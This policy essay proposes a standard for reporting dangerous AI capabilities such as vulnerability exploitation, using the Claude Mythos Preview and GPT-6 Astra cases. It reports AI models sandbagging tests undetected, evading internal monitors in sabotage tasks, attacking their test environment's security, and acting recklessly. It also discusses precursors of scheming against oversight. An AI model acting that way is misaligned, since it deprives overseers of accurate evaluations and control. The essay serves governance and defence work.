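# Reporting Dual-Use AI Capabilities: What a Shared Standard Should Specify and How Legal Protection Could Bring In More Finders

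## What a dual-use capability report is and who takes part

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI system that could seriously harm security or public safety but may also help defenders. Defenders are the agencies, companies and other bodies able to reduce that harm. The usual example is finding exploitable flaws in software. An intruder can use this ability to break into a hospital's network, and the firm that wrote the hospital's software can use it to fix the flaw first. A capability report is a structured account of evidence that a particular AI system has such an ability, whether or not any harm has occurred. People write these reports so that defenders can prepare before the ability spreads or becomes widely known.

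Reporting dual-use AI capabilities is a new practice. US policy researchers developed a full scheme for it in 2024, based on a method from cybersecurity. A US executive order already required some developers to report part of the same information, and it remained in force until January 2025. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic found that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could discover and exploit software flaws far better than its predecessors, and largely decided for itself whom to tell and who could use the model.

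### Capabilities, incidents, flaws and test results

The closest thing to a capability report in the Mythos Preview case was a pair of briefings in which Anthropic told the US Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) what the model could do. CISA helps to secure infrastructure such as banks and power plants. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the briefings in April. The briefings concerned an ability, so Anthropic didn't have to wait for an attack before giving them.

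An incident report covers an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did so or escaped its intended limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which sets out a model's abilities and test results, describes a few reckless actions that early versions of the model took while staff were trying them out. An account of one of those actions would be an incident report.

A flaw report describes a defect in an AI system or its safeguards that the developer could correct. In August 2023, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety found a class of attacks that worked on many language models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls defects shared by many models universal flaws and points out that the finder has to notify every affected developer separately, because recipients rarely pass reports on.

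A published evaluation result isn't sent to anyone in particular, and an attacker can read it as easily as a bank's security team can. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes the findings that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published on Mythos Preview. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. It also completed a 32-step simulated takeover of a corporate network in three of ten attempts, though the test network had no active defenders.

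The distinction between a flaw and a capability matters most in practice, because a capability usually involves nothing broken. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to hack; as Mosk explains, the skill came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. A developer can refuse certain requests or restrict access, but most of the repairs have to be made in other people's software. When Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Anthropic sent OpenBSD's maintainers an ordinary software report. But thousands of such bugs taken together are evidence about the model, and belong in a capability report.

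Existing forms are poorly suited to reporting capabilities. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting systems run or proposed by developers, security bodies and incident databases. The systems accept vulnerabilities, incidents, hazards or some mixture of these. The closest category to a capability is "hazard", a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but only five of the twelve accept hazards. A researcher who discovers that a public model can do something dangerous while working as designed must report the finding on a form made for something else.

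Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) argue in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* that capability reports could prevent the most serious incidents. A system that took only incident reports would be simpler to run, since an event either happened or did not, while anyone who acts on a capability report relies on an uncertain prediction.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

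Security specialists have long faced a similar problem with software flaws that attackers could exploit. Publishing a flaw at once alerts attackers before users have a remedy, but keeping quiet leaves it open for someone else to discover. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of privately telling those who can fix a flaw before making it public. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a process of gathering information from finders, sharing it among the parties concerned, and disclosing the flaw together with its remedy.

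CERT/CC distinguishes the finder of a flaw from the reporter, who notifies the vendor, though one person often fills both roles. The vendor created or maintains the product, and deployers install the patch. A coordinator helps the others work together, which is most useful when a vendor does not respond or several vendors' products have the same flaw.

Keeping a flaw secret protects users while the vendor works on a fix, and a deadline for publication discourages the vendor from delaying. CERT/CC generally aims to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, though it will negotiate and may publish sooner if there is significant evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of May 2026 describes a longer industry convention of 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes first. Under its *Coordinated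 Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, CISA also aims to publish at the same time as the vendor and the reporter.

Anthropic followed this practice in its Mythos Preview announcement, describing a handful of bugs that maintainers had already patched. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the bug's details. The hash doesn't reveal those details, but Anthropic can use it later to prove that it knew of the bug at the time. Anthropic said then that over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched.

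### The 2024 proposal

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues adapted this practice to AI after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, civil society and academia. Their scheme, written for US companies and US law, has three roles.

Finders are those who first obtain evidence of a dual-use capability. The coordinator, preferably a body inside the US government, receives reports, sorts them and passes them to defenders who can act on them. Defenders include government agencies responsible for a particular risk, the AI companies themselves, and others such as firms that provide computing power or make DNA to order.

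The finder sends evidence to the model's developer and to the coordinator. The coordinator judges how urgent the report is and assigns it to the agency that leads on that type of risk. That agency checks the finding and, if it is serious, convenes a working group of other agencies, companies and civil society bodies. The most serious cases go to the National Security Council. O'Brien and colleagues centralised reporting so that finders always have somewhere to report, but left the response to many specialised bodies because power grids and pathogens require different expertise. They expected between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, most of them from five to ten companies. Companies and agencies would also continue to contact each other directly.

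A defender's next step depends on the risk. An agency might order tests of other models of similar scale, to see whether the capability is already widespread, or press DNA synthesis companies to screen orders better. A developer might restrict access, delay release or help the government use the model for defence. These steps take time, and O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders have that time only while hostile actors either do not know about the capability or cannot obtain a system that has it.

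The cybersecurity model fits less well here. A software flaw has a vendor, and a good patch largely ends the problem, but no single owner can end a capability. Other developers will probably reach it within months whatever the first one does, and anyone who hears that it exists learns that it is possible. An embargo on a capability therefore gives people time to prepare, rather than the fix that usually comes from an embargo on a software flaw.

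O'Brien and colleagues found four gaps between their scheme and what existed in 2024:

- **Evaluation.** Tests for dangerous capabilities missed some of the risks that worried experts, and a test built for one company's model often did not transfer to another's. Nor was there agreement on which capabilities were dangerous enough to matter. The proposal takes better testing as given and does not try to supply it.
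- **Reporting.** Companies feared leaks and damage to their reputations, and finders outside the mandatory system had no clear office to write to.
- **Coordination.** No US body had both the task and the resources to collect reports and send them onward.
- **Defence.** Some risks had no owner. Biological and cyber threats fit existing agencies, whereas a model that deceives its operators or copies itself falls to nobody in particular.

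The coordination gap existed even though some companies had a legal duty to report. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies developing the most powerful models to give the government certain safety test results and related information. The reports went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The bureau had no mandate to coordinate and shared little with other agencies. The duty was also open to challenge in court, because it rested on a section of the Defense Production Act that earlier governments had used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned in June 2024 that the next administration might overturn it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted their own rules,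 but none of them replaces the federal duty.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) extends the 2024 scheme to systems inside AI companies and adds three things to report: signs that a model is evading oversight, thefts of models, and hidden backdoors. It also gives each jurisdiction its own coordinator and has all of them use a common report format. The wider scope would catch more problems, but each coordinator would need several kinds of expertise.

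### Claude Mythos Preview: the imagined case and the real one

O'Brien and colleagues illustrated their scheme with an invented story. Partway through training a model, a leading AI company finds that the model can autonomously detect and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The company reports this to the government coordinator, which passes the information to CISA. CISA repeats the tests, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Federal agencies then work with the company to find and patch weaknesses across several infrastructure sectors. A year later, a hostile state builds a comparable model and attacks, but achieves very little.

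Less than two years after they published it, the first half of the story more or less happened. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. By March some outside companies were using it too. On 26 March Fortune (2026) revealed the model's existence after finding a draft announcement in an unsecured data store. The draft described unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began.

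Anthropic did not release the model generally. Under the programme described in *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access for defensive work to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. In early June it added roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

The government's part differed most from the story. On 21 April, two weeks after the announcement, CISA still could not use the model, although the Commerce Department's testing centre was reportedly examining it and the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it. Britain's equivalent of the NSA had access through the AI Security Institute, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026). CISA got full access only in June, and Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) adds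 that the White House cyber office had still not set clear parameters for using it.

Choosing the defenders privately seems to have worked for those chosen. Mosk compared firms that had access with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of vulnerabilities relative to the Chinese firms, and took no longer to fix reported flaws. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. At least part of that fall may reflect a larger total of disclosed flaws, because the number of exploited flaws did not change in Mosk's comparison with large non-Chinese firms. The fall is therefore good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that attacks became rarer. Chinese firms also work under different disclosure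 rules, so they are an imperfect comparison group.

A shared reporting system would have changed some of this. If it had required a report within a set time of discovery, officials could have been notified in late February or March. Axios gives no date for the briefings, so that might have been several weeks sooner or hardly sooner at all. Other developers could also have received a private warning to test their own models. The larger change is that a coordinator, rather than Anthropic, would have chosen the defenders. Anthropic picked companies whose software many others depend on, which is a sensible rule, but infrastructure operators look to CISA to share threat information and help them set priorities. A coordinator would have had to include CISA from the start and explain whom it left out.

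It would not have solved the other problems. In April, CISA had been briefed on the model but had no access to it. A reporting duty provides only the briefing, and access needs a separate agreement. The agency had also lost more than a third of its workforce, which a reporting duty would not have restored. A coordinator could not have stopped the leak to Fortune or given the world the year's head start of the imagined case. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model. Maintainers would still have faced more bugs than they could patch. And a US coordinator would hardly have invited Chinese and Russian firms, even though people in many countries use their products.

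The case also makes voluntary disclosure look better than it is, because the developer itself found the capability, had searched hard for it, and had a commercial programme to build around it. A reporting system is most useful when someone else finds the capability or when the developer would rather say nothing.

### What each finder can see

Developers' own staff see the most, and see it first. They can test a model during training and try a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which better shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy. They can also monitor how the model behaves in internal use. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviours emerged only during this monitoring, after the initial review, when nobody outside the company could have observed them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting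 for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, treat weeks or months of such internal use as normal for the most advanced models. Employees also know what their managers decided to do about a worrying result.

Contracted evaluators test a model under an agreement with its developer, often before release. The evaluation group METR had worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic by 2024. An evaluator that works with rival companies can test their unreleased models against the same standard, which neither company can do alone. But the evaluator depends on each developer for access, and O'Brien and colleagues found no clear way to settle a disagreement between an evaluator and a developer about how serious a finding is.

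Government evaluators can make the same comparisons without a commercial tie. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on a test of exploit development that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's strongest model and 38.1 for Anthropic's best public one. Governments also have secret knowledge. A specialist at the Department of Energy can tell whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is correct, which most company staff have no lawful way to check.

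Independent researchers usually start testing a model after its release, and they try things its developer did not think of. Elicitation (the prompting, tools, fine-tuning or other effort that brings out what a model can do) keeps improving after release, so a model can turn out to be more capable than its release tests suggested. Independent researchers are numerous and do not answer to the developer, but they cannot examine unreleased models. Longpre and colleagues also found that many did not know which reporting channels existed.

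The 2024 list has no separate category for early customers or civil society groups. Early customers see what a model does to private systems. The internet company Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, for example, found 2,000 bugs in its own critical systems, 400 of them serious. Civil society groups hear from people who encounter AI systems in settings the developer never considered, and may notice a pattern of use before any laboratory tests for it.

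O'Brien and colleagues identified legal barriers for most of these finders. Companies risk exposing trade secrets or drawing regulatory action when they report, and breaching antitrust law if they share results with competitors. Employees and contracted evaluators had often signed non-disclosure agreements and lacked whistleblower protection. Anyone who draws nuclear secrets out of a model in a test, or makes a banned substance to check a model's recipe, may be committing a crime.

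## Deciding which capabilities to report and how soon

A reporting system needs a definition of the capabilities it covers, a deadline, and a reporting threshold, which is the level of evidence or severity at which a finder should report. O'Brien and colleagues borrowed the wording of their definition from Executive Order 14110. The order is no longer in force, but its wording is still a useful starting point. They were not satisfied with it, and many of the experts they interviewed independently complained that such definitions are too vague.

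### The executive order's definition

The order covered models that perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk" to security, the economy, or public health or safety, and gave three examples. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets. Or it might permit the evasion of human control through deception or obfuscation.

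The order's weapons example covers only models that help "non-experts". It leaves out a model that helps a trained virologist but is useless to a beginner, even though the virologist was already closer to making a weapon. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the leading models of 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, though the benchmark tests knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. Because the order introduces its examples with "such as", a developer could still report a model that helps only experts under the general phrase "serious risk", but another developer could read the same words and decide not to report it.

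"Substantially" needs a baseline. If ten public models already explain a step in making a toxin, an eleventh does not lower the barrier further, even though the eleven together have lowered it a great deal. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for one of its weapons thresholds. With a fixed baseline, developers cannot dismiss a model's contribution because other recent models already offer the same help.

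The order also lists design, synthesis, acquisition "or" use, so a model that helps only with buying ingredients seems to qualify, even if its user could never assemble the weapon. Anthropic's threshold for known types of weapon is narrower, because the model must help someone both obtain and deploy the weapon.

The cyber example has similar gaps. A model that turns published flaws into working attacks but never finds new ones does only half of "discovery and exploitation", yet it could still do great damage because many organisations install patches late. A model that can attack only one browser has a "wide range" of targets only if each of the browser's users counts as a target.

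OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that could evade control when testers told it to. It deliberately underperformed in tests without being detected, and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Yet it violated safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The order's word "permitting" suggests that the ability alone is enough. But a model that openly copied itself onto another company's servers would fall outside the order's example, because it deceived nobody.

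The order applied only to general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, comments by Schuett, Williams and colleagues on draft US guidance that used the same definition, estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models of that size, few if any of them seriously dangerous. The definition also misses biological design tools, specialised models for tasks such as designing proteins, which Schuett and colleagues wanted the guidance to cover. Since a capability report concerns what a system can do, a reporting standard has little reason to exclude small or specialised systems.

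Even the meaning of "dual-use" varies. CFG's *Double-edged tech* notes that export-control agreements use the term for goods with both civilian and military uses, that US rules on pathogen research use it more broadly, and that the EU's AI Act does not apply it to AI models. An international standard would do better to describe the abilities themselves than to rely on the term.

### Persuasion, autonomy, defensive uses and propensities

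O'Brien and colleagues would like future definitions to consider several additions, including persuasion, manipulation and political strategy. A model that is good at these could help with fraud or election interference. OpenAI nevertheless removed persuasion from its main risk framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company now handles it through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the framework covers only threats that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A slow shift in opinion across millions of conversations does not fit these criteria well, and defenders cannot prepare for it the way a software company prepares a patch. Persuasion is too broad to report as a general skill, but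 it is worth reporting when the evidence concerns a particular harmful task, such as talking bank staff out of their passwords.

Autonomy includes long-term planning, awareness of the model's own situation, and the ability to copy itself and acquire resources. It makes other dangerous abilities worse because nobody has to guide each step. But customers also want long-term planning from AI agents, so a duty to report it would cover most new commercial products. OpenAI still treats long-range autonomy and self-replication as research areas, for which it is developing threat models and tests. A narrower duty would avoid much of this problem by requiring finders to report a model that can copy itself to outside computers, or obtain money or computing power without permission.

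Reporting defensive uses would alert defenders to tools they could use themselves, as happened with Mythos Preview. But nearly every capable model helps defenders with something, so it makes more sense to describe defensive value in a report than to treat it as a reason to send one.

A report that covers only what a model can do would miss its propensities, or what it tends to do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, although it is the better hacker.

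Yet propensities depend heavily on test conditions. OpenAI later added a warning to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Developers can also often train away a bad tendency, which makes it a flaw, and once a model acts on the tendency, the result can be reported as an incident. A sensible compromise is to report a harmful propensity when the model also has a dangerous capability, since defenders then have to prepare for both.

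### Four kinds of reporting threshold

A finder also needs to know how much evidence is enough to report a capability. Developers and regulators can base this threshold on the computing power used in training, a benchmark score, measured uplift (how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than with other means) or expert judgement.

| Threshold | Cost of applying it | Who can apply it |
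|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Almost nothing | The developer and, roughly, its supplier of computing power |
| Benchmark score | Low for each run, but high for building and renewing the test | Anyone with access to both the model and the test |
| Measured uplift | High: participants, supervision and often months of work | Developers, governments and well-funded evaluators |
| Expert judgement | Days or weeks of scarce specialists' time | Whoever has both the specialists and full access to the model |

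Compute is the only one of these that a developer can apply before training begins. Schuett and colleagues suggested treating any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations as likely to be dual-use. But compute measures what goes into a model rather than what it can do. O'Brien and colleagues point out that better algorithms and cheaper hardware let later developers match the best earlier models at much lower cost. Adding tools can also improve an existing model without a new training run. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide who must test their models, but it cannot identify a capability.

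A benchmark measures performance, but its score can overstate or understate what a model can do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training (contamination), so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Without the second test, the perfect score would have been hard to interpret. A low score can be just as unreliable, because the tester may have elicited the model's abilities poorly or the model may have underperformed deliberately, as Astra did when instructed.

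Uplift comes closest to what the executive order meant by lowering a barrier. In a typical study, some participants attempt a task with the model and others use ordinary tools. But researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so they use harmless substitute tasks, which may be easier or harder than the real one. A study of students also reveals little about how much the model would help a well-funded team of people with doctorates. If the study takes months, the model may be on sale before the results arrive.

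Experts can weigh evidence that no single test captures. OpenAI's specialists tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. The model built a complete attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a web page file, and a separate one that gave an ordinary user account administrator privileges. OpenAI relied on both this work and the benchmarks when it decided that the model had crossed its highest cyber threshold.

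Outsiders have trouble checking expert judgement, and two sets of experts can disagree. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic disputed the decision and called the trigger a narrow jailbreak, a limited way around the model's safeguards. According to Hersman, the two sides had no shared factual basis and made up the rules as they went along. Access resumed less than three weeks after the withdrawal.

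These methods work best together. Compute can determine which developers have to test, a benchmark score can prompt a closer look, and experts can then decide whether to report. Uplift studies are usually too slow to trigger a first report, but they can confirm or correct one later. These studies matter most in biology, where a model's knowledge does not reliably predict what its users could do in a laboratory.

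### How developers word their thresholds

The leading developers' frameworks rely mainly on expert judgement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, rewritten in April 2025, has two levels. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI will not release a model with one until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A "Critical" capability could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and requires safeguards even during development.

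OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the Critical threshold for cyber. A model meets it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Anthropic's approach has become less rigid. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy attached required safeguards to each capability level and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them in time. The July 2026 version instead describes four thresholds in prose, covering known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None covers cyberattacks, which were the reason Anthropic held back Mythos Preview.

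The threshold for automated research is the most precise. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, so that two years' progress happens in one. For example, if computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

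An outside finder is unlikely to be able to tell whether a model has crossed lines like these. Only Anthropic has the figures on its own research. Suppose an independent researcher gets the public version of Astra to exploit two unknown flaws in a well-defended browser. The researcher does not know how many systems OpenAI counts as "many", or whether tools that the researcher wrote count as human help. The public version also refuses many requests, while OpenAI's published cyber results come from a version with special access for defenders. The frameworks do not specify the tests either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that the framework does not discuss the capability evaluations in detail. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

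O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers publish approximate thresholds for outsiders who want to report. These thresholds will be more useful if they describe something outsiders can observe, such as a model exploiting an unknown flaw in a fully patched and widely used product. The developer and the coordinator can then work out what the observation means for the developer's own thresholds.

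### Reporting early signs

If developers report a capability only once it crosses a threshold, the report may come too late for defenders to do much. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose that developers also report precursory capabilities, the simpler skills a model needs before it can have a dangerous one. They compare these to the skills of a bank thief, who must be able to hold tools before learning to pick locks, and must pick locks before opening a vault. The idea comes from nuclear safety, where engineers map the chains of events that could lead to an accident.

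Developers would agree on the precursors of each dangerous capability and arrange them in zones leading up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. They would report each precursor when they first identified it, before releasing the model. Pistillo and Stix give the example of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the earliest zones, a model can reason about itself and about others' ability to affect it. Later, it can reason about the need to undermine their oversight. Closer to the red line, it can hide its abilities and goals, first under weak oversight and then under strong.

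Some company frameworks already had partial lists of this kind in 2024. Anthropic's covered steps towards autonomy, such as navigating computer systems, accumulating resources and resisting shutdown. The new proposal would make the lists complete and common to all developers, and show which skills depend on which. It would also address a gap that Pistillo and Stix found: most rules and commitments of the time left unclear what developers should share and when. Google DeepMind, for example, was still exploring a policy for alerting outside bodies when a model reached its evaluation thresholds.

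The proposal has two weaknesses. First, the earliest zones in the scheming example describe almost any modern chatbot, so reports about them would give defenders no useful information. Developers could limit this problem by reporting only the later zones. Second, the method assumes that a model must pass through each step, which is easier to show for a reactor than for an AI system. A model might learn to avoid oversight because training rewarded doing so, without reasoning about who was watching. A missing precursor should therefore never count as proof that a model is safe.

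Several experts told O'Brien and colleagues that a reporting system built around sudden jumps could produce a "frog-in-boiling-water" crisis, in which risk accumulates in steps too small to report. For example, if a rule required a report only when a new model beat the previous one by 20 points on a hacking test, four successive models could each gain 8 points and raise the score from 40 to 72 without a single report.

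The solution is to compare each model with the last one reported, rather than the last one built. The third model in the example would then trigger a report, because it is 24 points above the starting level. Anthropic's policy includes a version of this rule. The company compares a new model's risks with those of all models whose risks it has publicly analysed, so unreported gains still count. Closer monitoring needs more staff, and the experts disagreed about how soon it would be necessary.

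### Why vague rules produce both too many reports and too few

O'Brien and colleagues expect unclear definitions to cause both over-reporting and under-reporting. A company that fears punishment for failing to report will send everything that might qualify. Too many reports can overwhelm the people who read them, as has happened at the US reporting line for child sexual abuse material. But if the law protects only reports about "dual-use capabilities", a company that is unsure whether its finding qualifies may keep quiet. Export-control law can give companies an even stronger reason to keep quiet, according to Hersman, because passing on weapons-related findings can be an offence, so a company may be safer telling nobody.

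A single developer might send dozens of routine test results, which it loses nothing by sharing, and withhold the one alarming result that its lawyers cannot classify. The reporting system would then appear to work well if judged by the number of reports.

Schuett and colleagues argue that official guidance should leave some ambiguity, because nobody knows exactly which models are dangerous. They recommend listing what is clearly included and clearly excluded, and accepting uncertainty in between. A reporting law could require companies to report only the clear cases, but protect good-faith reports of doubtful cases as well.

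### Deadlines

The rules have to specify when the reporting period starts, because evidence of a capability builds up over days or weeks of testing. A cyber intrusion, by contrast, happens at a particular time, even if the victim discovers it later. If the period starts with the first worrying test result, defenders get the earliest warning, but many such results will turn out to be mistakes. If it starts when managers formally conclude that a model has the capability, a developer can delay its report by putting off that conclusion.

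Anthropic's policy has the latter problem. The company promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The promise covers only automated research and sabotage by misaligned models, and the 30 days start only when Anthropic itself decides the risks are significantly greater. A better starting point is when testing staff can no longer rule the capability out. OpenAI used this standard for Astra.

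US cyber reporting offers two precedents for the deadline. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours of discovery, and federal guidelines that give government agencies one hour. Nobody can explain an intrusion in an hour, so such a short limit makes sense only if the first report can be brief and incomplete. Companies also have reason to need more time than agencies, because they have to consider their legal position before reporting, while an agency is reporting within its own government.

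In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that AI developers report every quarter. Replying for the non-profit Future of Life Institute in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) said that important developments could occur within days. He asked for notice of unforeseen dual-use capabilities within one week of discovery, followed by an entry in the next quarterly report. But because this covers only unforeseen capabilities, a developer that expected its next model to be better at hacking could wait for the quarterly report, although defenders need the warning just as much. Pistillo and Stix consider even two weeks, the limit in the EU's AI Act, too slow.

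A single deadline forces a choice between speed and accuracy. With two deadlines, a finder can send a short notice at once and a fuller report after further tests. OpenAI's handling of Astra in 2026 followed roughly this pattern:

- **7 August.** OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, having reached that conclusion the night before. The short notice named the model and the threshold, and described the first precautions.
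- **18 August.** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail on its security measures, and still described the evidence about Astra as preliminary.
- **1 September.** OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and published the main test results.
- **3 September.** It released the model together with the full system card, which it corrected and extended several times that month.

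If OpenAI had waited until it was certain, the first warning would have come 25 days later, two days before the release. It would have had little to submit if everything had been due on the first day. These notices were public, but a confidential first notice would give defenders the same time to prepare without alerting attackers.

Early notices will sometimes be wrong, and the system has to allow for this. After the forced withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a developer might reasonably fear that a tentative warning could force it to withdraw a product. It would then wait until it was sure, and the notice would no longer be early. The rules should therefore treat a first notice as provisional, let the finder withdraw it if later tests find nothing, and not count it as an admission that the model is dangerous.

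A limit of 72 hours for the notice and 30 days for the fuller report would fit the Astra case, with time to spare on the first. But one case from a company with a large testing staff is weak evidence. A small developer may need the coordinator's help to finish its tests within a month. Independent researchers usually have no duty to report, so for them a deadline can only be a recommendation. They should report what they have seen as soon as they can describe it, and leave further testing to people with better access.

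## What a report should contain

A coordinator who receives a capability report has to decide whether to believe it, how fast to act, whom to tell and how much to tell them. Every field on the form takes up the finder's time, so each should help with at least one of those decisions. Longpre and colleagues consulted finders, who wanted short forms, and the organisations that receive reports, which wanted thorough ones. The systems they surveyed range from 7 fields, on one of OpenAI's forms, to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

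O'Brien and colleagues drew up a list of fields for capability reports in 2024, but called it initial thoughts that needed testing in practice. The list covers the developer and its computing power in detail but includes little about the test. Once those details are added, ten fields are enough for most of the decisions a coordinator has to make.

### Ten fields and the decisions they serve

The coordinator will almost always have follow-up questions, so the form starts with **the finder and a way to reach them**. Knowing who the finder is also helps the coordinator judge what the finder could see. Only three of the twelve systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed accept anonymous reports. A finder who fears retaliation could use an address that hides their name but still receives replies. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel recommend a similar arrangement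 for flaws, in which the evaluator can stay anonymous and still talk to the developer while it reproduces and fixes the problem.

**The model and version** determine what the developer has to test and perhaps withdraw. A product name is rarely enough, because a name like "Claude" covers several families of models with different versions and modes, and people use them through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, the version, the access route and the user's location, but most forms collect only the model's name. The finder should also record the test dates, since a developer can change a model without changing its name.

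**Access and elicitation** details show how hard it would be for an attacker to get the same result. Every user already has a capability that one typed question brings out, but if it took specialists two months, only people who can match that effort have it so far. The finder should therefore list the tools, prompts and any fine-tuning used, the limits on time and attempts, and the approximate cost of the work.

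Developers often leave these details out of their reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting how models perform on chemical and biological benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses that standard to check three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports fully described how the developer elicited the model's capabilities.

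A report should describe **the task tested** so that the coordinator can judge how closely the test resembles a real attack and which agency should look at it. The Claude Opus 4 report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something. One question with the dangerous words blacked out would have shown them which it was.

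A report should also state the format of the answers, because it can affect how models compare. OpenAI tested o3 and an earlier model, o1, on laboratory problems with a single correct choice, and both scored 59%. The test's maker, SecureBio, later had the models pick out every correct choice, which is harder, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A coordinator who had seen only the first pair of scores would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at these problems.

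**The result and its uncertainty** help the coordinator decide whether to act now or ask for more tests. Finders should give counts, such as 14 of 20, because "70%" could come from ten attempts or a thousand. McCaslin and colleagues also want the number of runs, a confidence interval and usually both the average and the best score. The average describes how the model normally behaves, while the best score matters because an attacker can keep trying and may need to succeed only once.

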